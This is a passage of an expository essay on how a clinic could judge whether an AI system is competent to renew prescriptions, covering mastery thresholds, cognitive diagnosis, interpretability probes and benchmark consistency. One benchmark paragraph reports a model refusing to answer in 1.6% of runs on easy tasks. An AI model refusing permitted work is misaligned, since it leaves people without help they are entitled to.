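| ASSISTments, US middle-school math | 88.9% | 11.3% | 0.567 | 0.750 |
| EdNet, Korean test preparation | 57.3% | under 1% | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| DBE-KT22, Australian university course on databases | 66.7% | 100% | 0.514 | 0.772 |
| Junyi Academy, Taiwanese school math | 98.6% | 4.7% | 0.508 | 0.701 |

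Part of the difference arises because one method estimates the chance of mastery and the other estimates the chance of a right answer. With the clinic's settings, three right answers give a 0.975 chance of mastery but only a 0.88 chance that the next answer will be right. A threshold of 0.95 for the chance of a right answer could never be reached, because even certain mastery gives only a 0.90 chance. The data also matter, as in the database course, where students got 72% of questions right overall and the neural methods passed every student.

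The Bayesian method's predictions were barely better than chance. On the American records, sequences that passed the 0.80 threshold took an average of 1.4 exercises to reach it, and raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 changed later success by less than half a percentage point. A clinic that used this method and threshold would get a precise-looking number that did little to separate good systems from bad ones.

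Meng and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold by its consequences. They score each threshold τ with the formula

U(τ) = PMH₅(τ) − a × ATMₙ(τ) − c × [1 − Coverage(τ)]

PMH₅ is the share of correct answers on up to five questions after a student passes. ATMₙ is the average number of exercises before passing, rescaled from 0 to 1. Coverage is the share of sequences that pass. The weights a and c reflect how much a school wants to avoid extra practice and holding students back.

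Suppose that with a lenient threshold, 90% of students advance, with the least practice, and then get 70% of answers right. With a strict threshold, 11% advance, with the most practice, and then get 83% right. If the penalty weights for practice (a) and for students who don't advance (c) are both 0.05, the strict threshold scores higher, 0.74 to 0.70. If c is 0.30, the lenient one scores higher, 0.67 to 0.51. Across the 30 pairs of weights in the study, the average best threshold for the neural methods ranged from 0.50 to 0.95. The higher success after a strict threshold may come partly from selection, since fewer and stronger students pass.

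The usual threshold of 0.95 is therefore a convention. In *Personalized Stopping Rules in Bayesian Adaptive Mastery Assessment*, Sapountzi, Bhulai and colleagues (2021) found that designers typically use 0.95 with Bayesian methods, a 50% to 70% chance of a right answer with some others, and three to five right answers in a row in the simplest systems. A clinic would also have to include the harm from each error in the formula.

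### Questions that need several concepts

Many of the clinic's questions test more than one thing. To refuse the propranolol, the system may have to know that asthma rules it out and notice that the record is two years old. Cognitive diagnosis is a family of methods for such questions. It starts with a table, called a Q-matrix, of the concepts each question requires. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) describes building this table by hand as the main obstacle to using cognitive diagnosis on a large scale.

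The best-known version is the DINA model, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". It assumes that an examinee needs every concept on the list, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. Let α_k be 1 if the examinee has mastered concept k and 0 otherwise, and let q_k be 1 if the question requires it and 0 otherwise. Then

η = α₁^q₁ × α₂^q₂ × … × α_K^q_K

is 1 if the examinee has everything the question requires and 0 if anything is missing. (Concepts that the question doesn't require drop out, because any number to the power of 0 counts as 1.) The chance of a right answer is

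P = (1 − S)^η × G^(1 − η)

which is simply 1 − S with all the concepts and G without.

Suppose the clinic starts with a 0.50 chance that its system has mastered contraindications and, independently, a 0.50 chance that it has mastered dates in records. As before, the guess is 0.20 and the slip 0.10. The system incorrectly answers a question that requires both concepts, and each estimate falls to 0.36 because the clinic can't tell which concept was missing. It then correctly answers a question about dates alone. The estimate for dates rises to 0.72 and the estimate for contraindications falls to 0.22, a difference that a score of one out of two does not show. The estimate for contraindications falls because a lack of mastery there is now the more likely cause of the earlier mistake.

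The exam has to include questions that separate the concepts. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) describes the problem that arises when a concept appears only in combination with others. If every question about old records also involved asthma, no number of answers would show whether the system could handle old records.

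The model also assumes that an examinee who has mastered two skills can use them together as easily as separately. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (Xia, Schmucker and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that students can find a skill harder alongside a second one than on its own. The clinic should therefore test the combinations that come up in its work, even if the system does well on each skill separately.

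### When the examinee is an AI system

These methods come from work with students, who are expected to improve as they practice. The tutoring software that Xia and colleagues simulate uses a learning rate of 0.2, with a prior of 0.25, a guess of 0.2 and a slip of 0.1. With these settings, the estimate can't fall below 0.2, and three right answers in a row raise it from there to above 0.95. So a system that got 100 questions wrong and the next three right would pass. That may be reasonable for a student who has learned the concept along the way, but a language model's weights don't change during an exam.

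The clinic should therefore set the learning rate to zero. It should also put each question in a new conversation, since a model can pick up hints from earlier questions in the same text. But once the learning rate is zero, the order of the answers stops mattering. After R right answers and W wrong ones,

odds of mastery = prior odds × ((1 − S)/G)^R × (S/(1 − G))^W

With the clinic's settings, each right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by 4.5 and each wrong one divides them by 8. With no change in mastery to track, the estimate is just a count of right and wrong answers in another form. The clinic might as well report the count, which is easier to understand and doesn't depend on a guessed prior.

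Updating the system does change it, possibly for the worse. Bayesian tracing cannot represent a loss of skill, because it assumes that nobody forgets. Suppose the clinic carries over its estimate of 0.975 but allows a 20% chance that the update has destroyed the skill. The estimate falls to 0.78, and two right answers raise it to 0.986. Two answers are a very light check on a program that may now behave differently. *Interpreting Learning Under Competing Models* (2026) extends the DINA model to mastery that changes over time. The extended model might suit a series of versions better, though the paper is about human learning.

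A vendor may also run thousands of identical copies of a system. Testing one copy tests the weights of all of them, whereas testing one doctor reveals little about other doctors. But the copies count as a single examinee, and an error that one copy always makes will occur at every clinic that uses the system.

To see whether slips are random, the clinic can also ask an AI system the same question 100 times, which would be pointless with a person who remembers it. Two systems could both average 90% on 100 yes-or-no cases, with one right 90% of the time on every case and the other always right on 90 cases and always wrong on ten. Taking the majority of three answers would raise the first system's accuracy to about 97% and leave the second's at 90%. If the ten cases are the pregnant patients, the second system has a gap in its understanding that knowledge tracing would record as a slip rate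 of 0.10.

Students' slips have a different explanation. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues attribute them to weak knowledge, which practice strengthens, but answering more questions won't strengthen a model's fixed weights. Even for a human examinee, a list of right and wrong answers can't show whether an error came from carelessness or a gap in understanding. *ConceptKT* (Kang, Tang and Yen, 2026) uses 4,048 worked math solutions by six students, with labels for each type of error that depended on seeing the students' work. Of these solutions, 13.2% were wrong because of careless mistakes, including arithmetic errors, and 11.4% because of gaps in understanding.

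The formulas also treat every answer as separate evidence. If the clinic asks about propranolol and asthma in three different wordings and the system always answers all three alike, three right answers should count as only one, and the estimate should be 0.66 instead of 0.975. Corbett and colleagues saw something similar in an algebra tutor. When a problem called for the same step twice, students tended to do better the second time, then worse again at the start of the next problem, because the second time they could repeat what they had just done.

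Memorized questions also weaken the evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system saw any given question during training and recalls the answer. A system without the concept will then be right 60% of the time instead of 20%, and one with the concept 95% of the time instead of 90%. Three right answers now raise the estimate from 0.30 to only 0.63. The clinic could raise the guess rate to allow for this if it knew how much the system had memorized, but vendors seldom disclose enough about their training data, so writing new cases is more dependable.

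### Research that tests AI models this way

Most current research on knowledge tracing and language models uses the models to assess or imitate students. Kang and colleagues ask language models to predict which questions a student will get wrong and which concepts the student is missing. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) leaves predictions of skill mastery out of its evaluation, arguing that language models can deal with whether an answer is right but not with hidden mastery. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) similarly argues that language models lack a mechanism for tracking a student's changing knowledge. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), researchers tell a model which skills to pretend to have, and it answers as a student with those skills would.

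No published work seems to use Bayesian or deep knowledge tracing to decide whether an AI system is competent enough to act. The closest is *BEAGLE* (2026), in which a program grades an AI agent's code and uses the Bayesian formulas to update an estimate of the agent's mastery, with the threshold for mastery set at 0.70. But *BEAGLE* uses the estimate to control what the agent pretends to know, so that it behaves like a believable learner.

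Several teams now use cognitive diagnosis with AI models as the examinees. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted the DINA model to the answers of 2,765 language models on 903 competition math problems. They grouped the problems into 28 skills by the similarity of their texts, then used the pattern of answers to correct the groups. For example, one problem looked like an exercise in complex numbers, but judging by the answers, it mainly required solving equations.

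The average guess rate was 0.15. The average slip rate was about one half, meaning that a model judged to have every skill a problem required still got it wrong about half the time. The problems were hard for these models, which solved only 26% of them on average and were far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Even so, a slip rate this high suggests that the 28 skills leave out much of what it takes to solve a problem. Ranking the models by average mastery gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. The profiles may still show where a model is weak, but they add little to a comparison of which model is better overall.

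Another difficulty arises when a license requires a whole list of skills, because estimates that are usually right about each skill can still often be wrong about the full list. Liu and colleagues simulated answers from the DINA model itself, which real answers won't follow as neatly, using 30 skills, 1,000 questions, and guess and slip rates of 0.3. With 3,000 simulated examinees, the method classified individual skills correctly 98% of the time but got all 30 right for only 61% of the examinees. Doubling the number of questions raised the latter figure to 94%.

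A larger study, *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covers 3,811 models, 9,523 questions and 100 skills. A language model listed the skills that each question required, and human reviewers accepted 84% of a sample of these assignments. Each model gets a score between 0 and 1 for each skill, rather than a yes or no. The scores were stable when the researchers repeated the analysis from different random starting points, unlike those of a rival method whose dimensions had no names.

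The method can also reduce the number of questions needed. When it chose each question based on the earlier answers, 20 answers gave about as good an estimate of a new model's benchmark scores as 100 answers to randomly chosen questions. That would save considerable money for a clinic that pays pharmacists to write and grade cases.

Arda and colleagues also tested their method on questions it hadn't seen. The predicted overall scores were very close to the real ones, with a correlation of 0.989 across the models. But predictions of whether a particular model would get a particular question right were correct only 68% of the time. A clinic could use the method to estimate how many of 1,000 renewals a system would get right, provided they resembled the test, but not to predict reliably which ones.

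## Looking for the concept inside the network

All the evidence so far comes from a system's answers, but its internal activity could also provide evidence. If the clinic found that the system uses the concept "contraindication" internally, it would have some reason to trust the system with patients unlike any in the exam. Researchers can now read a great deal of information from a network's activity, but the network doesn't always use that information.

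### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a network's internal activity. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which the clinic could use to test whether its system's activity distinguishes requests for contraindicated drugs from safe ones.

1. The clinic collects requests that doctors have labeled, say 500 contraindicated and 500 safe.
2. It runs the model on each request and records the activity at one layer, which is a list h of perhaps several thousand numbers.
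3. It trains the classifier on 800 of the requests. Training finds a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a constant b that together best separate the two groups.
4. It tests the classifier on the other 200 requests.

The probe's estimate of the chance that a request is contraindicated is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

where w · h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. If the activity were just the two numbers 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −1, the sum in the exponent would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and P would be about 0.82. The model's own weights don't change at any point. The test on new requests is essential, because a classifier with several thousand weights can separate 800 requests perfectly even if their labels are random.

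### What a successful probe can mean

Suppose the probe gets 97% of the new requests right. The model's activity may represent contraindication, or it may represent only the names of drugs and diagnoses. In the second case, the probe itself may have learned which names tend to come with a dangerous label.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They used probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and using that label wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can do well on the control task only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy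 on the control task.

| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe could memorize almost any set of labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

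*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability for AI safety, still defines selectivity in this way. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the measure, pointing out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, where the best strategy is pure memorization. Selectivity is therefore useful for catching a probe that memorizes, but a selectivity of 26 points doesn't correspond to any particular amount of understanding.

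A control can also target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted activity from different positions in a model's written reasoning into another run, then trained probes to predict whether this would recover the right answer. Activity from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among cases at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls. The clinic would need a similar check if most of its contraindicated requests came from a hospital and most of its safe ones from a web form, since a probe might detect only the hospital's writing style.

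### Changing the activity

Even a selective probe shows only that the network's activity contains some information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the activity and see what happens to the output.

Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes a well-known success in probing a network trained on the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained the network on lists of moves without showing it a board or the rules. A probe could read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of about 2%. The researchers then altered that activity so that the probe read a different board, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. The network's predicted moves shifted to ones that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to it. This is good evidence that the network's predictions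 depended on the information the probe read.

Very strong interventions are easy to overinterpret. Beckmann and Queloz recount how researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model and set its activation to ten times its normal maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The experiment shows that the feature can affect the output, but not how much it contributes at normal strength when someone asks for directions in San Francisco.

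A gentler method, called patching, copies activity from one ordinary run into another. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used it on small networks that find a digit of a number written in another base. The input is a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the division gives 15.94, which rounds down to 15, so the answer is 15. The networks got 99.83% of new problems right.

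The formula suggests computing B^D, dividing N by it, rounding down and taking the remainder. Linear probes found each of these quantities in the networks' activity. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 1.00 for B^D and 0.96 for N / B^D. A similar linear formula that used only the raw values of N, B and D scored 0.25 and 0.50. These results strongly suggested that the networks were following the formula.

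Darade and Thorat then tested the position of the input D, where N / B^D was easiest to read. They replaced what the output received from this position with what it would have received in a run with a different N, B or D. If the position was passing on N / B^D, changing any of the three should have changed the answer. The networks gave their original answer every time when only N or only B was different, but gave the other run's answer 99.84% of the time when only D was different. So D was the only information from this position that affected the answer. A wider search found mostly separate routes for N, B and D that came together only at the output.

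Much of the information the probes read was already present before training, when the networks couldn't do the task. Similarly, the clinic might read "kidney function too low for this drug" from its system's activity even though the system decides from the drug's name alone.

### Encoded but not used

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in language models. They placed unrelated words on the squares of a hidden grid and gave models a long list of words that traced a random walk from neighbor to neighbor. As the list grew, the models' activity for neighboring words became more alike, until it reflected the layout of the grid. The researchers wanted to know whether the models could use this layout.

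In one test, four open models had to name a word that could come next in the walk. They did this reliably when the walk was part of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer after a short gap, even though their activity reflected the grid equally well in both cases.

In another test, the models saw up to ten examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and had to apply it to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, they were right about 40% of the time. Naming a random neighbor would have scored 33% on the rule "move one square down". When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so an inability to learn the rule explains only part of the failure.

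The evidence that the models failed to use the grid is indirect, because the researchers didn't alter the models' internal activity. They measured the layout by averaging that activity over stretches of the walk, and the activity reflected the layout less faithfully once the same words appeared in the examples of the rule. So the information may never have reached the part of the text where the models needed it.

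The team also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. They did better than the open models when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Still, a clinic that explains its own codes for patient risk in the prompt can't assume the system will apply them, even if a probe finds the codes in the system's activity.

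### A middle layer learned unevenly

In ordinary tasks, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a network needs. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses an artificial task in which these steps are known exactly. The network receives a series of boards, each with five slots that hold a total of four weights. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weight in each slot. The upper layer depends only on the first slot's total, which switches a hidden mode on if it is high, switches it off if it is low, and leaves it unchanged if it is middling. The network has to predict the chances that the next board's first slot will be low, middling or high. These are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when the mode is off, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when it is on.

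Tsiokos trained small networks on the predictions alone and then probed them for the totals. For the first slot, a linear probe was right on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the other four slots, whose totals the predictions don't require, its accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In a different version of the task that required all five totals, probes could read them all. If few of the clinic's 40 drugs depended on the liver, a system that learned from its renewals might likewise develop a good representation of asthma and a poor one of liver disease, and nobody would notice until the clinic added a drug that depended on the liver.

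The networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of what the study allowed. But for some sequences of boards, their probabilities were off by 0.25, which is as bad as getting the mode completely wrong. Three networks from a later round misread 473 boards, and 433 of those had a first-slot total at or next to a cutoff between categories. Fewer than 4% of all possible boards are that close to a cutoff, so a probe that is right 97% of the time could miss most of them. The clinic should therefore include many patients whose kidney function is just above or below the limit for a drug.

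Tsiokos also varied how the totals reached the part of the network that makes predictions. The table shows how many of the 24,435 boards each of three networks misread.

| Source of the totals | Misread boards |
|---|---|
| The network learns to compute them, but the prediction doesn't receive them | 331, 725, 637 |
| The network learns to compute them, and the prediction receives them | 117, 43, 39 |
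| The researcher supplies exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value | 0, 0, 2 |
| The researcher supplies exact totals as ordinary numbers | 317, 121, 10 |

Connecting the totals to the prediction reduced the misreadings by a factor of about 3 to 17. The same exact totals worked much worse when represented as ordinary numbers.

Further training could also destroy the lower layer. Tsiokos started with networks that computed the totals correctly in all 1,555 possible cases for a slot. After one step of training on the predictions, they were right in only 393, 5 and 518 cases. When Tsiokos kept that training from affecting the part that computed the totals, the totals remained correct in every case. A vendor's update could do similar damage to a concept the clinic had already checked.

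Tsiokos distinguishes five things people tend to conflate when they say a network "knows" a quantity: an outsider can read the quantity from the network, the network computes it correctly, it reaches the prediction, it survives later training, and the predictions are reliable. A probe measures only the first. The networks studied had only about 40,000 weights each, and whether larger systems learn in the same uneven way remains to be tested.

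### A circuit for clock arithmetic

Researchers have worked out a network's whole method for at least one task, clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that adds numbers modulo 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2.

As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the network represents numbers as rotations. To add a and b, it does the following:

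1. It represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number, and does the same for b.
2. It combines these using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which give the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the numbers wrap around automatically.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

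With a single value of k, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the best-scoring wrong answer. For 110 + 5 with k = 1, the correct answer 2 scores 1 and the wrong answer 3 scores 0.998. With k = 30, the answer 3 scores −0.10, so adding the two scores easily separates 2 from 3. But 6 still gets 1.90 out of a possible 2, so more values of k help. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found three to eight values of k and confirmed their account by removing parts of the network's activity.

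Freeborn repeated the training on 60% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got these right, but it did badly on the rest for a long time before suddenly improving. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the general circuit forms gradually while the network still fails on new sums, and performance on them jumps only when the memorized answers fade. Nanda and colleagues followed this process by measuring how well the network did with only its main values of k, or without them.

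Here an internal measurement detected a competence that the network's answers didn't yet show. It could also distinguish a network with the circuit from one that had only memorized answers, even if both scored perfectly on familiar sums, but testing them on a few unfamiliar sums would be easier. The researchers had to understand the circuit before they could measure it, and different training settings can produce different circuits. They also had an exact rule for addition to look for, and nobody has one for contraindication.

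### A map of Manhattan and a law of gravity

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the Manhattan route model's routes, adding an invented street only when the routes left no alternative. To check whether scattered mistakes could explain the invented streets, they also added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's internal map was incoherent.

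In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a highly accurate map in the model's internal activity. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from that activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they inserted the pattern for one intersection and then gave the model a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection strengthened more than any other on 76.6% of the streets they tested. They also found a kind of compass that pointed toward the destination. Removing it left the moves legal but made distant places hard to reach.

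The model failed because it lost track of its location. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. On unfamiliar trips, the signal for the current intersection can become so weak that the pattern for another intersection becomes stronger, and the model then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Test trips had a median of 32 moves, compared with nine in training. Strengthening the signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks with more layers did much better on the same task.

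The new analysis overturns the earlier conclusion about the map, but the model still navigates poorly. When testers repeatedly forced it off its route, it made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides. A grade based on the accuracy of its map would have been close to perfect. The diagnosis is useful mainly for fixing the model, which needs a better way to track its position rather than more training on streets.

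In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues asked a similar question about a model that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. They briefly trained it on a few examples to predict the force on a planet, then looked at how it generalized. If its predictions had been organized around Newton's law, the forces it produced should have obeyed that law. They didn't, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

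The researchers call their method an "inductive bias probe", although it doesn't read internal activity. Across their experiments, models that did better on such tests also adapted better to new tasks that relied on the same underlying structure. The Manhattan case suggests some caution, though. If a model fails to extend the examples correctly, it may have no such law, or the brief training may have failed to make use of one.

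### Fractured understanding

Freeborn offers a general account that makes sense of many of these results. A system understands a property of something to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It contains an internal model that is adequate for the purpose.
- The model tracks the property without merely memorizing examples.
- Fixed procedures connect the model to the world, such as the code that turns a patient's record into tokens and an output into a refusal.
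- The system itself can use the model to derive predictions.

The last condition excludes information that only an outsider can extract. A probe that researchers train afterward is not part of the system's competence unless they build it into the system. If the clinic built in a probe that blocked dangerous renewals, the combined system could get credit for it.

Freeborn suggests detecting memorization by changing details that shouldn't matter and checking that the prediction stays about the same. The clinic could do this without looking inside the network, by changing a patient's name or the order of entries in a record.

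According to Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, deep learning systems often acquire real understanding, but it tends to consist of many local regularities instead of a few general principles. Training finds these regularities easily, and once they predict well enough, further training does little to replace them. The system may then fail when a small change to a case brings it under a different regularity.

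One of Freeborn's examples uses Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. A baseline network fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time. It captured real patterns, including the times when Mars appears to move backward, but contained no orbit. A second version could adjust only the size, shape, timing and orientation of an ellipse around the Sun. It found an orbital period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse is from a circle) of 0.096, close to the modern values of about 687 days and 0.093. Freeborn acknowledges that this version had much of Kepler's insight built in. The comparison shows how much depends on giving a network the right variables, but it doesn't show that a network would find them by itself.

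The hypothesis fits Tsiokos's networks well, since their grasp of the lower layer was good where the predictions needed it and poor elsewhere. It fits the Manhattan model less neatly, because that model's map was accurate nearly everywhere and the problem was in how the model used it. The hypothesis also allows exceptions, such as the circuit for clock arithmetic, so no single case could refute it. Freeborn's examples are all small networks, and the paper leaves large language models for later work. A clinic can best use the hypothesis to decide what to test. Testing pairs of nearly identical records that call for the same decision should show where one patch ends and another begins.

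### Could an internal measurement serve as a grade?

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested probes in a setting much like the clinic's. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or a drug that was unsafe for a patient's kidneys. A linear probe on the model's activity ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. A keyword search of the model's replies found warnings for only 65 of the hazards, or 45%, but it missed many valid warnings. A better program raised the figure to 73%, which still left a large gap between the probe and the replies.

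The probe seems to have picked up the hazards that the model missed. Even if it had ranked all 65 flagged hazards perfectly, it would have needed to rank the 79 missed ones above harmless cases about 97% of the time to reach its overall score. The clinic wants this kind of evidence, an internal signal of danger when the model's answer contains no warning.

But the probe may have detected who wrote each case rather than whether it contained a hazard. A doctor wrote half the cases, and 66% of those contained hazards, compared with only 6% of the other half, which were real messages from patients. A probe that could only tell the two sources apart would still rank a hazardous case above a harmless one about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. The 98.2% was measured on both sources together, so a convincing test would compare hazardous and harmless cases from the same source.

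If the probe did hold up, the clinic could use it to decide which requests a doctor should see. The clinic would have to choose a threshold, and a lower one would catch more hazards but raise more false alarms. If the probe's scores for hazardous and safe requests follow bell curves of equal width, then at an accuracy of 98.2%, a threshold that catches 90% of hazards also flags about 5% of safe requests. Among 1,000 renewals with 40 hazards, the doctor would see 36 hazards and about 44 safe requests, which seems manageable.

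Predicting the model's own errors is harder. Basu and colleagues found a direction in the activity that separated the hazards the model flagged from those it missed with 81.4% accuracy. On the same bell-curve assumption, a monitor this accurate would have to flag about half of all correct decisions to catch 90% of the errors. The 81.4% figure is probably too high, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same 144 hazards that it then separated. Roughly 40 of the 79 apparent misses were warnings that the first keyword program had overlooked, so the direction may partly reflect how the model phrased its warnings.

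The team also tried to correct the errors by changing the network's activity. Their best method fixed 19 of the 79 misses but spoiled 4 of the 65 correct warnings, and a method based on thousands of hazard-related features changed nothing. They suggest instead using a probe to send risky cases to a person, which is a more realistic use of their findings.

A grade for a whole system would need a different kind of threshold. No one can yet say that a probe accuracy of 95%, or a selectivity of 20 points, is enough to license a given act. Setting such a threshold would require internal measurements from many systems and those systems' later failure rates on the same kind of work. Beckmann and colleagues made a start by using internal measurements to compare versions of the route model at different stages of training. The model's representations of legal moves and of the direction to the destination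 matured before it could locate itself precisely. But these comparisons cover one narrow task and are far from establishing a pass mark for prescribing.

Probing also requires access to a model's internal activity. Lepori and colleagues couldn't examine this activity in the Gemini and GPT-5 models because the companies don't release it. A clinic that rents a closed model would have to rely on the vendor to run the probe, and to retrain and recheck it after each update.

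The clinic should also compare the probe with simpler checks, such as asking the model a second time whether the patient has any reason to avoid the drug, or training a classifier on the text of the request. Suppose the system made 20 errors on a set of past requests, and the second question caught 14 of them while the probe caught 15. If both caught the same 13 errors, the probe would add only two. If they had only nine in common, the probe would add all six that the second question missed.

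## How uneven and inconsistent AI competence is

An exam score, a mastery estimate or a probe reading can justify licensing a system to act only if the system's success on the tested cases carries over to similar cases and holds when the same case is repeated. The leading models of late 2026 meet both conditions far more often than earlier models did, but less often than their average scores suggest.

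*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) credits the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It also cites an earlier field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Potemkin rates measure one form of jaggedness, the gap between defining a concept and using it. Tsiokos's small networks showed one way that training can produce such a gap.

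Contraindication, the clinic's own concept, is a good example of this unevenness. *LABEL* (2026) tested five small open models on 1,800 facts about drugs and diseases. The largest model was 18.3 percentage points more accurate than the smallest on what drugs treat, but only 5.0 points more accurate on contraindications. Ordinary writing about a drug usually mentions what it treats but often leaves out who must never take it, so the models may have had little to learn from. When given a passage that stated a contraindication, the models used it as well as they used one that stated a treatment. The leading systems are far larger than these models and may have a smaller gap. Still, a clinic that checked a system's knowledge of propranolol by asking what the drug treats might overestimate how well the system knows its contraindications.

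### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*Humanity's First Exam*, which researchers at Google published in November 2026, measures how consistently models succeed at elementary tasks, such as counting how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image, form 136 families, each with an original and three variants. A variant changes surface details, such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but requires the same skill and reasoning. The researchers ran each of 18 models on every prompt six times, without tools.

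If a model gets c of n runs right, its chance of success on a single attempt, pass@1, is c/n. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. To estimate pass^k from the six runs, the researchers calculate how often k runs drawn at random would all be right:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The family version of pass^4 multiplies the results for the four prompts, which gives the chance that all 16 attempts succeed.

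Suppose a model gets three prompts in a family right on all six runs and the fourth right on five of six. It succeeds in 23 of 24 runs, or 95.8%. Of the 15 ways to choose four of the six runs on the fourth prompt, five avoid the failure, so pass^4 for that prompt is 5/15. The family's score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%. This estimate is crude for one family, but the average over 136 families is more informative.

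| Model | One attempt | All four attempts at a prompt | All 16 attempts at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than seven points apart on a single attempt but more than 29 points apart when all 16 attempts must succeed. Part of Opus's shortfall comes from refusing to answer, which it did in 1.6% of runs. Without refusals and other missing answers, its family score would have been 67.4%. A clinic might mind refusals less than wrong answers, since a doctor can take over a case that the system declines.

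The researchers conclude that top models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because the 12 best models had at least a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts at a family. But this test is very easy to pass, since one right answer to any of the four prompts is enough. Across the models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six runs, where asking again wouldn't have helped.

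### Do errors cluster by skill?

A mastery estimate assumes that a system that fails one question about contraindications is more likely to fail others. In *Humanity's First Exam*, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing its close variants. For the top 12 models, the correlation within each family of variants was between 0.09 and 0.20, where 0 would mean that failing one prompt doesn't help predict failure on the others, and 1 would mean that a model passes or fails the whole family together.

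For a model that fails a share p of prompts, with a within-family correlation r, the chance that it fails a second prompt after failing the first is

p + r(1 − p)

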